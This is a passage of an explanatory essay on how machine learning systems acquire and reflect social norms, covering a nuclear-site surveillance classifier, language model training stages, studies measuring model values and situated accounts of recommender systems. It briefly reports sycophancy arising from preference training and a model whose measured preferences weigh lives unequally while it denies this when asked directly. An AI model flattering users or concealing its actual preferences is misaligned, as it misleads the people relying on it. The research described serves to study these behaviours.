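# How machine learning systems acquire and reflect social norms

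## What a norm is and how one enters a learned system

A machine learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The program contains adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes them until its output fits the examples. Cameras that detect intruders, recommendation lists on video platforms and the language models behind chatbots are all built this way. Because people supply most of the examples and judge many of the results, the systems' behaviour also reflects what those people consider acceptable. For example, a chatbot apologises, declines some requests and suggests how much to tip, and a surveillance system marks one way of moving past a fence as harmless and another as a threat.

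Computer scientists, philosophers, economists and sociologists have all asked where the social norms in machine learning systems come from. They disagree about the answer and about what would count as finding a norm in a machine, so the terms need careful definition.

### Norms, sanctions and values

A social norm is a group's shared standard of acceptable behaviour, which members maintain by how they react to people who follow or break it. Most norms are unwritten and depend on the situation. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) gives the example of laughing, which is appropriate at a party but not at a funeral.

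A sanction is a reaction that penalises breaking a norm, and in daily life it is usually mild. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, asked 22,863 people to judge scenes such as someone listening to music on headphones at a funeral, and to rate possible responses: an angry remark, gossip, avoiding the person in future, or doing nothing. In every country, people found the remark, the gossip and the avoidance more appropriate when they thought the behaviour was worse. The responses people favoured varied by country, and people were readier to accept gossip where they disapproved of physical confrontation and ostracism. Those are opinions about imagined scenes, but Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, found a similar range of responses in 1,507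 cases from the lives of 257 people. People tended to confront an offender when they were the victim or had more power, and to gossip when they had less. Rewards can also enforce norms, and Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024), in *In search of animal normativity*, count praise, teaching and inclusion in group activities among them.

These reactions separate a norm from a mere regularity. For Westra and colleagues, a pattern is a norm if the community's reactions to conformity and non-conformity explain why individuals stick to it. They give the example of animals in a dry region that all drink at the one water source. Thirst and terrain explain the whole pattern, so a solitary animal that had never met another would drink there too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives a human example, brushing one's teeth in the morning, which hardly anyone does because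 others do. The entry also describes a norm that existed without a matching regularity. Among the Ik, hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Turnbull studied during a famine, hunters went out alone so that nobody could expect them to share a kill. An observer would have seen almost no sharing, although the norm was strong enough that hunters went out of their way to avoid having to share. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) turns Westra and colleagues' idea into formal tests for groups of AI agents.

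Norms are also somewhat arbitrary. Economists describe this using the idea of an equilibrium, a combination of choices at which nobody can do better by changing their own choice alone. *Social Norms* (Young, 2007) gives the example of two parties who get nothing unless they agree to the same contract. Contract A pays them 5 and 1, contract B pays 3 and 3, and contract C pays 1 and 5. Suppose everyone expects A. The party who gets 1 would prefer C, but would get 0 by asking for it alone, so A persists. B and C are stable for the same reason. The game therefore has multiple equilibria, and a group could have settled on any of them from similar conditions. Similarly, people can queue or push, and drive on the left or on the right. Anagnou and Salge cite survey data from more than 300 Indian villages in which nearly everyone within a village divided the crop between landlord and labourer on the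 same terms, while villages with similar soil and rainfall used different ones.

An equilibrium need not be a norm. If two strangers splitting a dollar happen to demand 43 and 57 cents, neither can gain by changing only their own demand, but the split isn't customary, as fifty-fifty is. Drivers keep to the left mainly to avoid a crash, and some writers call such cases conventions and reserve "norm" for rules backed by disapproval; Young uses one word for both. Some norms also persist without any remaining sanction. People tip a waiter in a foreign city they will never visit again because they have internalised the norm.

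A value, as distinct from a norm, is what a person or system ranks as better or worse. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) treats values as goals that hold across situations and matter relative to one another, so the ranking shows when two of them conflict, such as a career and a close relationship. Many studies of language models measure values by questionnaire or dilemma and use the results as a stand-in for norms, but the two can differ even in people. In a study that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, every landlord interviewed would have rented to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords guessed that only half of their fellow landlords would. A survey of their values would find no objection to unmarried tenants, even though they expected many other landlords to object. The encyclopedia's review of the evidence suggests that such expectations often drive behaviour. A model's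 answers to a values questionnaire correspond at best to the landlords' answers about themselves.

For a more pointed test, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, wrote scenes in which a local custom conflicts with somebody's preference, and had language models choose which should prevail. In one, a guest at an Indian dinner would rather start while the food is hot than wait for the host. Models from the Llama and GPT families most often chose the preference, while Mistral's almost always chose the custom. The test distinguishes a norm from a preference, but it still measures deference to a custom in a written scene, where nobody reacts to the model's choice.

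### A surveillance system, step by step

It is easiest to see how a human standard gets into a machine by looking at a small system. Grosman and Reigeluth observed a European research project to detect threatening behaviour around sensitive sites, which they discuss in *Perspectives on algorithmic normativities* (2019). The European Commission funded the project, and about a dozen companies, universities and public bodies took part. The trial sites were a nuclear power plant and a nuclear waste store, both in Sweden. Grosman and Reigeluth date the project from 2012 to 2015, but Cyberwatching.eu lists it as running from August 2013 to October 2016.

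The engineers began with what other people wanted. Sweden's radiation safety authority was considering requiring plants to watch the terrain outside their double fence as well, according to Vinnova's *Extended physical intrusion protection for nuclear plants*, a notice from the Swedish innovation agency about a separate project at the same plant. The *Final Report Summary* in CORDIS, the Commission's research database, describes the typical user as a security operator who controls the area around a building and calls in guards or the police when something looks wrong. The engineers read the regulations, visited the sites and interviewed security workers, who wanted few false alarms because frequent ones would disrupt surveillance instead of helping it. Somebody had already decided whose wishes counted. People who jog or fish near a power plant also have an interest in avoiding false alarms,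 but the engineers' inquiry, as Grosman and Reigeluth describe it, centred on the security staff.

Next the engineers turned the wish into numbers. A false positive is a harmless scene that the system marks as threatening, and a false negative is a threatening scene that it marks as harmless. From counts of these, engineers build metrics, which are formulas for scoring a system's behaviour. In their simplest form:

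false alarm rate = false positives ÷ all harmless scenes

miss rate = false negatives ÷ all threatening scenes

A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, typically gives each scene a score and raises the alarm when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more missed threats. The arithmetic doesn't determine how many wrongly stopped joggers are acceptable to avoid missing one intruder, so someone has to decide, and the right answer for a nuclear plant will not suit a car park.

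To count the system's errors, the engineers needed a ground truth dataset, a set of examples whose human-made labels determine whether an answer counts as right or wrong. They wrote scenarios the system should handle, such as a jogger near the plant, a boat approaching the waste store at speed, and a truck driving straight at a fence. Then, on two occasions of about a week each, they acted out the scenarios themselves, running awkwardly through an empty field full of cables while cameras, thermal sensors, microphones and Doppler sensors recorded them. Back in their laboratories, they went through the recordings frame by frame, circled the moving bodies and labelled what each was doing.

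Human judgement has the most influence here. The engineers decided which behaviours a guard would worry about, how a threatening person moves, and what to call the result. Because they scripted, performed and labelled the scenes, a high score on such data shows agreement with their idea of an intruder, but is little evidence that real intruders look like that.

The wording of a labelling question can change the answers. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes, including a school meal policy and a building's rules on dogs. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people labelled each item in each of two ways. Some participants saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. Others never saw the rule and only said whether certain features were present, such as high sugar content, and the researchers then applied the rule mechanically.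 This second method produced more violations, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and by less than 8 for clothing and online comments. A gap remained even when participants were told what the features were for. In all four settings, models trained on the factual labels found more violations than human judges did. The rules were made up and the answers had no consequences, so the gap may be a different size at a power plant. But two engineers may well end up with different systems if one labels a clip "running towards the fence" and the other labels it "threat".

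Training itself is a loop. A script feeds the algorithm a batch of scenes, the algorithm assigns each to a category, the script compares the results with the labels, and a correction rule adjusts the algorithm's parameters to shrink the difference. Then the next batch goes in. In a neural network, which passes its input through layers of weighted connections, the usual method is backpropagation. It works out how much each weight *w* contributed to the total error *L*, and the correction moves that weight a small step *η* in the direction that lowers the error:

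*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The same rule would fit the network to the opposite labels just as easily. What the algorithm treats as a threat depends on the labels and on a few other choices that Grosman and Reigeluth list: which features of a scene to use (speed, trajectory, colour), which error function, and which kind of algorithm.

Grosman and Reigeluth describe the engineers here as instituting norms, which means helping to set new standards, and the machine as following norms, which means acting on standards that already exist. They count this arrangement as one of three kinds of normativity in such systems. It also leaves enforcement to people. The project's objective, as stated on CORDIS, was to support a human operator without replacing one, so when the alarm sounds, a person decides whether to send a guard.

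### The stages of a language model

A language model goes through the same loop on a far larger scale, and what counts as the right answer changes from stage to stage. Developers vary the order of the stages and skip or repeat some, but most current chatbots go through the main ones.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. It assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The error for a passage is the sum of −log *p*(next word | words so far), and each term is large when the model gave the actual next word a low probability. The ground truth is what somebody wrote. The corpus includes etiquette guides, court rulings, insults, novels and forum threads in which regulars scold a newcomer, so it contains norms, breaches and sanctions, with no labels showing which of them the writer approved of. People who write a lot online count for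 more than people who don't, and the developer's filters shift the balance again. Anagnou and Salge think the model picks up tendencies such as agreeing with a group at this stage. They call the result an emulated stake, because the model acts as if fitting in mattered although it has never had a reputation to lose.

Everything after that is post-training, which shapes behaviour through example answers, preferred answers or rewards. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects requests with example answers and trains on them with the same prediction error as before. The system learns from these examples how a good assistant behaves, including how it greets, when it refuses and how much it hedges. The people who write the examples follow the company's guidelines. Often another language model writes them instead, and the system then picks up manners which that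 model learned in its own training.

Preference optimisation uses comparisons. A rater sees two answers to one request and picks the better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on these pairs without an intermediate scoring model, by minimising

−log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The error falls as the preferred answer's probability, measured relative to the frozen copy's, grows compared with the rejected answer's. The raters' taste and the question their employer asked them both shape the model at this stage, but each pair records only which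 answer won, not whether the rater liked its accuracy, its courtesy or its agreement with the user.

Reinforcement learning replaces fixed examples with a score. The model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scorer is a second model trained to predict raters' preferences. Anagnou and Salge point to this method as one recognised cause of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses such scores to compare several answers to the same request. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training makes the first two answers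 more likely and the last two less likely. If all four earn the same reward, the rewards don't push the model in either direction. The amount of social material that enters the model depends on the scorer. A program that checks a sum adds very little, but a written rubric for judging whether a reply is respectful adds somebody's idea of respect.

Post-training does not shift all models towards the same social norms. Borah and colleagues compared open models before and after post-training. Llama shifted strongly towards letting personal preference override custom and Qwen shifted slightly the same way, while DeepSeek and Mistral shifted towards custom. The models were small, and the study measured only the combined effect of post-training, so it cannot show whether the example answers, the comparisons between answers or the rewards caused these shifts.

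Once the model is in use, instructions add more norms without changing its weights. The company that runs the product usually puts its own text ahead of the conversation, and the user adds requests and documents. These, together with the task and the surrounding institution, make up the deployment context. Some instructions state a norm, such as a ban on discussing competitors, while others only imply one. Anagnou and Salge give the example of telling a model that it is in a Japanese listening bar, which leaves the model to infer the expected behaviour from its training.

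The last route is retraining on users' reactions. Ratings, abandoned chats and requests for a second attempt can all become data for the next round of post-training. Recommender systems have long worked this way. According to Grosman and Reigeluth, they train largely on records of what users did with earlier recommendations, and each round of recommendations shapes the next round of records, so the ground truth changes along with the system. A user's thumbs-down is perhaps the closest thing in this sequence to an everyday sanction, but users may just as easily give one for a wrong date or an unwelcome truth as for a broken norm.

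### Where the views part

Researchers who accept this account of the stages still disagree about where the norms are. Some hold that training embeds norms in the model, as properties that suitable tests could detect. Others, who give situated accounts, locate norms in the joint activity of people, institutions and systems, which in the surveillance case would include the classifier, the operator and the guard at the fence. A third group doubts that technical and social causes can be cleanly separated at all. Grosman and Reigeluth note that to speak of social norms entering a technical system, one must already be able to say which parts of it are social and which are technical.

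The disagreement is sharpest over practical questions. When a test reveals a norm, does the norm belong to the model or to the test setting? Can anyone trace it to the corpus, a rater's guidelines or a line in the instructions? Do interacting systems produce norms that no single model has, and do deployed systems learn the norms of the people around them? What should be tested before a system is deployed, and who is responsible for it afterwards: the developer of the model, the seller of the product or the institution that uses it?

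## The view that norms sit in the model and can be read off it

On this view, an embedded norm is a property of a trained model, much as a maximum load is a property of a bridge, and it stays the same from one user to the next. Philosophers of technology used ordinary objects such as dikes and knives to work out what it could mean for an object to carry a value. Computer scientists have since tried to measure the values that models carry, using the models' answers and internal activity.

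### Values by design and values by use

Philosophers in this debate use "value" to mean something that people have good reason to favour, such as safety, regardless of what a particular person or system ranks highly. Ibo van de Poel asks how to check whether an AI system respects the values that expert groups have listed for such systems, including fairness and human autonomy. The designers' intentions aren't enough to establish this, because a design can fail, and neither are results in use, because one crash in freak conditions doesn't make a self-driving car unsafe.

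By Van de Poel's definition, a system embodies a value if it serves that value when people use it properly, and does so because somebody designed it to. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers built it to hold back floods and it does. A bread knife can kill, but it doesn't embody killing as a value because nobody designed it for that. The makers of a faulty pacemaker meant it to serve the wearer's well-being, but it doesn't embody that value because it fails to serve it.

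On this account, an AI system includes hardware, people and rules as well as software. In the surveillance project at the Swedish nuclear sites, the cameras and sensors would count as technical artefacts and the security operator as a human agent. Institutions are the rules that people follow, such as an instruction to send a guard after certain alarms. A classifier that kept adapting to what it recorded would be an artificial agent, and the coded rules that constrain such agents are technical norms. Technical norms work by cause and effect, so unlike social norms they don't depend on anyone's expectations or disapproval. The system embodies a value if it serves that value because of parts that someone designed for that purpose, even if other parts contribute nothing. Van de Poel thinks researchers put too much effort into building ethics into artificial agents, and would sometimes do better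 to work on the technical norms that constrain them.

Learned norms that nobody intended are hard for this account to handle. During pretraining, a model may pick up a habit of deferring to customers or of treating one country's table manners as universal. Because no designer intended the habit, the model doesn't embody whatever is good or bad in it by van de Poel's definition, even if the habit appears reliably in tests. Van de Poel discusses a similar case, a recommender system that keeps showing people one-sided material although its designers only meant to serve customers. He argues that once a harm keeps recurring, the designers have a duty to redesign the system, and that until they do, it fails to embody a positive value such as respect.

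That assigns responsibility sensibly, but it makes an auditor's job harder. Suppose a developer notices an unplanned courtesy in its model, likes it, and writes it into the product's instructions. Van de Poel counts a new plan for use as a redesign, so the model could now embody a value it didn't embody before. An auditor couldn't detect this change by testing the model's weights, because they would be the same.

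Michael Klenk objects to any reliance on intentions. Nobody can observe an intention, and many intentions fit the same design choice, since a maker may pick wood because it is cheap, local or pleasant to touch. If somebody copies a product exactly but for different reasons, two indistinguishable objects may have different values. Relying on intentions also fixes an object's value when it is designed, although people constantly find new uses for old things. Van de Poel's allowance for redesign partly answers this last objection, but not the others.

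Klenk bases his own account on affordances, which are the things an object enables a particular user to do in particular circumstances. A chair, for example, lets an adult sit down but may be too high for a toddler. An object embodies a positive value if it gives some people, under some conditions, an ability that there is reason to welcome, and a negative value if there is reason to oppose that ability. An assault rifle makes killing easy, so it embodies a negative value whatever its designer intended, and would do so even if it lay unused on an uninhabited planet.

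This suits learned systems much better, because an auditor only has to ask whether a chatbot makes persuasive insults easy to write, not whether anyone meant it to write them. But almost any object can be used for almost anything. Klenk mentions a comic film in which a murderer spends years killing someone with a spoon. Tollon (2022), in *Artifacts and affordances*, considers Klenk's version insufficient and proposes asking whether an affordance is meaningful and grading it by its force. A chatbot that produces an insult without being asked would then get a different grade from one that produces it after a user has spent an hour trying to get it.

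Klenk's definition also includes the users and the conditions, so an auditor applying it must specify both before reading norms off the model. Those who doubt that social and technical causes can be separated reject the word "embedding" itself.

### Choices between pairs of outcomes

Researchers who measure values in models set aside the question of design and study which things a model prefers to others. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that a language model's opinions are unrelated to one another and merely repeated from its training data. They reasoned that if a model has values of its own, its preferences should be consistent. For example, a model that prefers a kayak to a mug and a mug to ten dollars should also prefer the kayak to ten dollars.

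Researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed these in pairs to 23 models, 18 open and 5 proprietary, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. They asked each question 20 times, ten times in each order, because a model with no clear preference often picks the same letter regardless of which event it labels. The 500 descriptions form 124,750 possible pairs, so to save money they used a program to select about 9,000, favouring pairs that seemed closely matched or whose events had rarely come up.

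To turn the choices into a scale, the researchers used a method named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. A Thurstonian utility gives each outcome a bell curve instead of a single number. The mean μ represents how much the model favours the outcome, and the variance σ² represents how much this fluctuates from one answer to the next. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

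P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance along a standard bell curve into a probability. Suppose outcome A has a mean utility one unit above that of outcome B, and both have a variance of 1. The gap of 1 divided by √2 is about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76, so the model should choose A about 76% of the time. If the gap were two units, it should choose A about 92% of the time. A fitting procedure adjusts all the means and variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible.

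Any set of choices will yield some scale, so it matters how well the scale fits. Mazeika and colleagues held back some of the comparisons and checked whether the fitted utilities predicted them. The utilities for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, predicted them correctly 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, fell below 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles.

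In more capable models, a gamble's utility was also closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, which is how decision theorists expect a rational agent to treat risk. The researchers also asked open questions without A-or-B options, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time, so the scale only partly predicts free answers.

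Mazeika and colleagues also varied how they questioned GPT-4o and its smaller version. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the request, replaced A and B with other labels, and placed the question within long records of programming work. The resulting rankings correlated strongly with one another, which is good evidence that the preferences don't come from an accident of wording. However, the programming records were unrelated to the choices, and Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that utilities shift when the choice is part of a task.

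Some of the values that came out were disturbing. To compare how a model weighs different people's lives, Mazeika and colleagues measured the utility of various numbers *N* of each and fitted the curve

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

with a separate *a* and *b* for each group. The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of the numbers that give equal utility. By this method GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the same model may deny any such preference if someone asks it directly.

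Because the curves are logarithmic, a slight preference for one group can produce an extreme rate. If two curves have the same *a*, their utilities are equal when *N*₂/*N*₁ = exp((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*), so a gap of 2.3*a* between the curves gives a rate of ten to one. That gap is small when *a* is small, meaning that the model's utility hardly changes between ten lives and a hundred. Mazeika also said in an online discussion that the rates come much closer to one when models reason before answering, and suggested that the quick and the considered answers could be seen as different sets of values. If so, an auditor would have to decide which set to report.

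A ranking of outcomes also differs from a norm, since people can prefer a mug to a kayak without anyone disapproving. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that utilities represent duties poorly, since a utility function can represent an absolute duty only by using infinite values. Someone who follows a rule against reading other people's diaries, for example, doesn't weigh how interesting a diary is against its owner's distress. Utilities can show how low a model ranks a breach of the rule, but they can't naturally represent the idea that an act is simply not done.

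If values sit in the model, a developer should be able to change them there. Mazeika and colleagues tried this on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They first simulated a citizens' assembly, in which a larger Llama model played six citizens per question, with profiles drawn from US census data. They then fine-tuned the small model to match the assembly's votes. On comparisons left out of the training, its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. However, the assembly's views were a language model's simulation of what Americans think.

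### A stable core in 106 models

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 106 models (23 closed and 83 open) 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll on religion, politics, economic life and society. Using this survey let them compare the models with about 95,000 people. They asked each question with 625 different backgrounds, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy, for about 150,000 queries per model. They converted the answers into scores on ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including power, tradition and benevolence.

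Language models change their answers when the wording changes slightly, which Zhang and colleagues call swing, yet the models also return to certain positions when users try to correct them, which they call rigidity. To explain this apparent contradiction, the researchers treat a model's values as a cloud of scores instead of a single point. The centre is the position the model keeps returning to, and the width shows how far its answers stray.

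Most models' clouds were further from even their closest country than the two most dissimilar countries were from each other. About 92% of the squared distance came from the position of the centre, so little of it came from models being more or less varied than people. About half of the 21 models checked for variation varied less than the population of any country. Nine of the 12 closed models listed came closest to a type of person who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction, and who makes up only about a tenth of the survey's respondents. Zhang and colleagues call the process value crystallization and think it probably results from pretraining data and human feedback that both favour whatever sounds most positive.

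This is the best evidence so far that models have a default position of their own, since a mixture of the people in the corpus should fall among them. The evidence that the position is firmly held is weaker. The clouds for two Claude models had spreads of 0.45 and 0.48, while those for the GPT models ranged from 0.07 to 0.15. The open models had a lower average spread than the closed ones, even though the researchers regard them as less fully crystallized. Part of the case for rigidity comes from a test where models predicted the emoji in a tweet and often repeated the same wrong answer, which is weak evidence about values.

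To separate what belongs to the model from what comes from outside, the study splits each expressed value into parts:

**v** = **v**_P + Δ**v**_E + Δ**v**_C + ε

The prior, **v**_P, is the model's score when it answers directly with no background instructions. It reflects the trained weights, so someone who believes that norms are embedded in the model would look for them there. The environment term, Δ**v**_E, is the shift that the prompt causes, and the cognition term, Δ**v**_C, is the shift when the model reasons step by step before answering. The last term, ε, is whatever the sum of the other three leaves out, such as interactions between prompt and reasoning.

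The other terms also have considerable effects. Prompts about social norms significantly changed eight of the ten values, and prompts about hierarchy changed six. Reasoning raised the scores for hedonism and achievement most. It also made models about 12% less sensitive to their surroundings overall, though more sensitive to descriptions of risk.

Zhang and colleagues then asked what it would take to change each of the ten values in two small models, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen. They tried a prompt first, then step-by-step reasoning, then fine-tuning, and stopped when the shift was comparable to a typical difference between countries. A prompt alone was enough in 12 of the 20 cases on one dataset and 17 on another. Tradition was the only value for which prompting fell short in both models on both datasets, and in the Qwen model fine-tuning failed to shift it as well. So a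 sentence or two of instructions can shift all but a small part of the prior in these two models. More of the defaults might persist in larger models, but the researchers didn't run this comparison on them.

### Reading internal activity

All of this evidence consists of answers, and a model can give an answer for many reasons. A more direct approach is to look inside. When a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers train to predict something from those numbers, by giving each activation *h* a weight *w* and adding up the results:

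score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Together the weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far a sentence lies along it.

Mazeika and colleagues fed single outcomes to three Llama models and trained probes to predict each outcome's mean utility and variance from the activations. In the smallest model, which has about a billion parameters, the probe predicted the model's choices between outcomes barely better than chance. Accuracy rose with model size, and in the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, it approached the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to the choices. The models saw each outcome alone, so the activations contained information about its rank even without another outcome to compare it with. The researchers conclude that large models contain representations of utility, and that their values are more than a pattern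 in their output.

The probe doesn't show that the model uses this information to choose. A model needs to represent what people like and dislike in order to predict what they will write, and a probe could pick up that knowledge even if the model's own choices depended on something else. One way to test this is to push the activations along the direction while the model is choosing and see whether its choices change accordingly. Mazeika and colleagues left such interventions to later work.

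Researchers can look for the direction of a character trait, such as sycophancy, in a similar way. They collect replies that show the trait and replies that don't, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. They can use the resulting direction to measure the trait in new replies, and adding it to the activations or subtracting it should strengthen or weaken the trait. To look for a norm, they could compare replies that respect a custom with replies that breach it. They would have to choose the examples carefully, because if the respectful replies were also more formal, the direction might only track formality. Zhang and colleagues recommend developing measures based on internal activity, since surveys written for people may miss features of a model's values that have no human counterpart.

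### What the view offers an auditor

Van de Poel wanted to judge a system before anyone used it, because the values it realises in operation become visible only afterwards. That would be possible if norms sit in the model. Many companies can build products on one model, and if its norms carry over into those products, an auditor could test the model once, before release, and all of those companies could rely on the result. If the test found something objectionable, the developer would be the obvious party to fix it.

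The tests are easy to standardise. The pairs selected in *Utility Engineering* require about 180,000 one-letter answers per model, which a computer can collect and score without human judges. Auditors could give every model the same outcomes and compare the results, though Mazeika and colleagues warn that such comparisons are imperfect because models may make different assumptions about the current state of the world. For example, a model that assumes cancer is already cured might assign little value to news of a cure. Trhlik and colleagues doubt that models have fixed preferences, but even they write that a reliable model-level system of preferences would be highly desirable for oversight.

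*UtilityLens* (Ren, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a commercial service for companies, regulators and researchers that would identify a model's values, compare them with other models' and eventually rewrite them. Ren and Lee also helped write *Utility Engineering*.

Even if each version of a model needed testing only once, every new release would need its own test. Zhang and colleagues found that successive releases within a model family had different value profiles.

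## The view that norms arise in the activity a system takes part in

A test before release can only record how a model behaves before its users have reacted to it, so it misses much of what situated accounts consider important. After release, people adjust to the system, its developers retrain it on what those people do, and standards form or change in the process. On this view, a norm belongs to the activity as a whole and can't be identified from the model's weights alone.

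Grosman and Reigeluth developed one version of this view in the article that also describes the surveillance project at the Swedish nuclear sites. They use "normativity" to mean the process by which an activity comes to set norms, and they distinguish three kinds. Technical normativity is the way an algorithm's design, mathematics and hardware constrain engineers, who could not reliably train networks with many layers until backpropagation came along in the 1980s. Socio-technical normativity is the process by which engineers build people's standards into a system through metrics and labelled examples. Behavioural normativity arises as a system and its users respond to each other, following existing standards and helping to set new ones.

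Behavioural normativity goes against an old contrast, which Grosman and Reigeluth trace to Kant, between organisms that set their own norms and machines that follow norms given to them by others. When a machine goes wrong, people usually blame its engineers or users, so they don't see the odd behaviour as a new way of doing things. Learning systems blur this contrast, because retraining changes their behaviour in ways that even their engineers struggle to predict or explain.

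### A recommender and its audience

Platforms such as YouTube and Netflix use collaborative filtering, which recommends to each person what people with similar histories chose. Engineers mostly score these systems by how much users engage with the results. Much of their work narrows what the system can do. They pick the metric, define the error function, clean the data and keep the results in line with the company's interests. Grosman and Reigeluth accept this, but give two reasons why the system doesn't simply settle on a standard that someone fixed in advance.

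A recommender system's learning has no end point. A single training run stops when the error is low enough, but engineers start another once users have supplied enough fresh data. The system's recommendations also change the behaviour from which it learns. This idea comes from the philosopher Ian Hacking's account of how people change in response to the categories that others put them in, so that the categories soon need changing too.

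They then ask what would count as a false recommendation. In the surveillance project, a person was either jogging or not before the classifier gave an answer, so a false alarm was easy to define. Suppose a platform recommends a Korean drama to someone who has never watched one, and three episodes later she is a fan. Her viewing record now confirms the recommendation, but she might never have watched a Korean drama without it. If the platform had recommended a Danish thriller, her record might have confirmed that instead.

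Engineers often test a recommender by holding back part of a user's history, having the system predict it, and counting every wrong guess as an error. Grosman and Reigeluth's account of recommenders drew on an offline experiment of roughly this kind, in which users could not react to the system's suggestions. Their argument about live platforms therefore rests on technical literature and reasoning, rather than on observation of a feedback loop between users and recommendations.

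To deal with the puzzle, they separate two senses of erring. An error is a correctable departure from a norm. Errancy is unexpected behaviour, which may turn out to be the start of a different norm. If a music service puts a sea shanty in a running playlist, an engineer may treat it as a bug. But if runners keep the song and start adding shanties to the playlists they share, the same output was the first instance of a new habit. Nobody could tell which it was from the output alone, because that depends on how people respond and whether the activity lets them respond.

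This is why Grosman and Reigeluth indefinitely put off the search for the "true norms" of algorithms or of society. They object to the popular claims that algorithms manipulate us and that algorithms are biased, because both lead researchers to look for a norm behind the activity. They would rather ask where in the activity the learning takes place. They still think discrimination can be remedied, since engineers can describe the discrimination they suspect, build a metric for it and set requirements for the training data. But they would also like designers to give systems more leeway, so that unexpected behaviour can prove useful. More leeway may suit a music service, but it would be a poor choice for a nuclear plant's alarm.

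### Learning as taking part

The view also depends on what "learning" means. The essay *learning machine learning* notes that in AI the word generally refers to a system getting better at some decision as it takes in more data. The education researcher Anna Sfard calls this the acquisition picture of learning and contrasts it with participation, in which a learner gradually comes to take part in a practice. For example, a new member of a choir can acquire the notes from a recording, but becoming one of its singers also means breathing with the others, responding to the conductor's looks and, after some years, perhaps having a say in how the choir sounds.

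*Play it again* (Reigeluth, 2023) favours the view that norms arise through participation. It argues that learning takes time, that nobody can do it for someone else, and that what counts as having learned depends on what a group values. A rising score on a fixed measure captures little of this. At best, a standardised test shows what a pupil still has to learn, but it doesn't show what the learning means to the pupil.

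Reigeluth also uses the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon's distinction between training, which adapts behaviour to a goal, and learning, which can change the goal. By that standard, most machine learning is machine training, because engineers judge it by an objective they set beforehand. This seems to contradict the earlier article, in which recommenders help to institute norms. The two positions are consistent only if the goal can change elsewhere in the activity, among the users or the engineers.

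Reigeluth uses a comparison with play to suggest how that might happen. Chess players follow the rules, but the rules don't determine their style, and over the years players invent openings and argue about what makes a game beautiful. Play is divergent when it opens up new ways of behaving, and convergent when something pulls it back towards a set goal. Recommending is a kind of play on this account, since viewers show the system what they like, the system predicts what they will like next, and the exchange continues. But the players are unequal, because the company chooses the objective and can correct any drift away from it. The system's evidence is also poor, because a viewing record looks the same whether somebody watched a political video in agreement or to make fun of it.

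Reigeluth also argues, drawing on a chapter written with Michael Castelle, *What Kind of Learning Is Machine Learning?* (2020), that nobody can recognise that a situation has several good outcomes as long as a close-knit group of engineers sets one objective and expects the algorithm to learn on its own.

*Why machine learning is a misnomer* rejects the word "learning" for what algorithms do. Guile (2023) accepts the word but considers finding patterns in data a narrower kind of learning than sociocultural theorists mean. The situated view could still hold in either case, because it locates norms in the activity and not in the machine. Grosman and Reigeluth's stronger claim that the recommender is a social partner would be harder to defend.

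### A public broadcaster builds a recommender

*Democratic Algorithms* (Poechhacker, 2024) describes the development of a recommender at a public broadcaster in Germany. Poechhacker, a sociologist, worked in the team developing the broadcaster's new video-on-demand website from spring 2016 to summer 2017. German law obliges public broadcasters to offer a broad, neutral and objective selection of information. The team noticed early on that this duty conflicted with the usual recommender techniques, which select programmes by their similarity to what a person has already watched.

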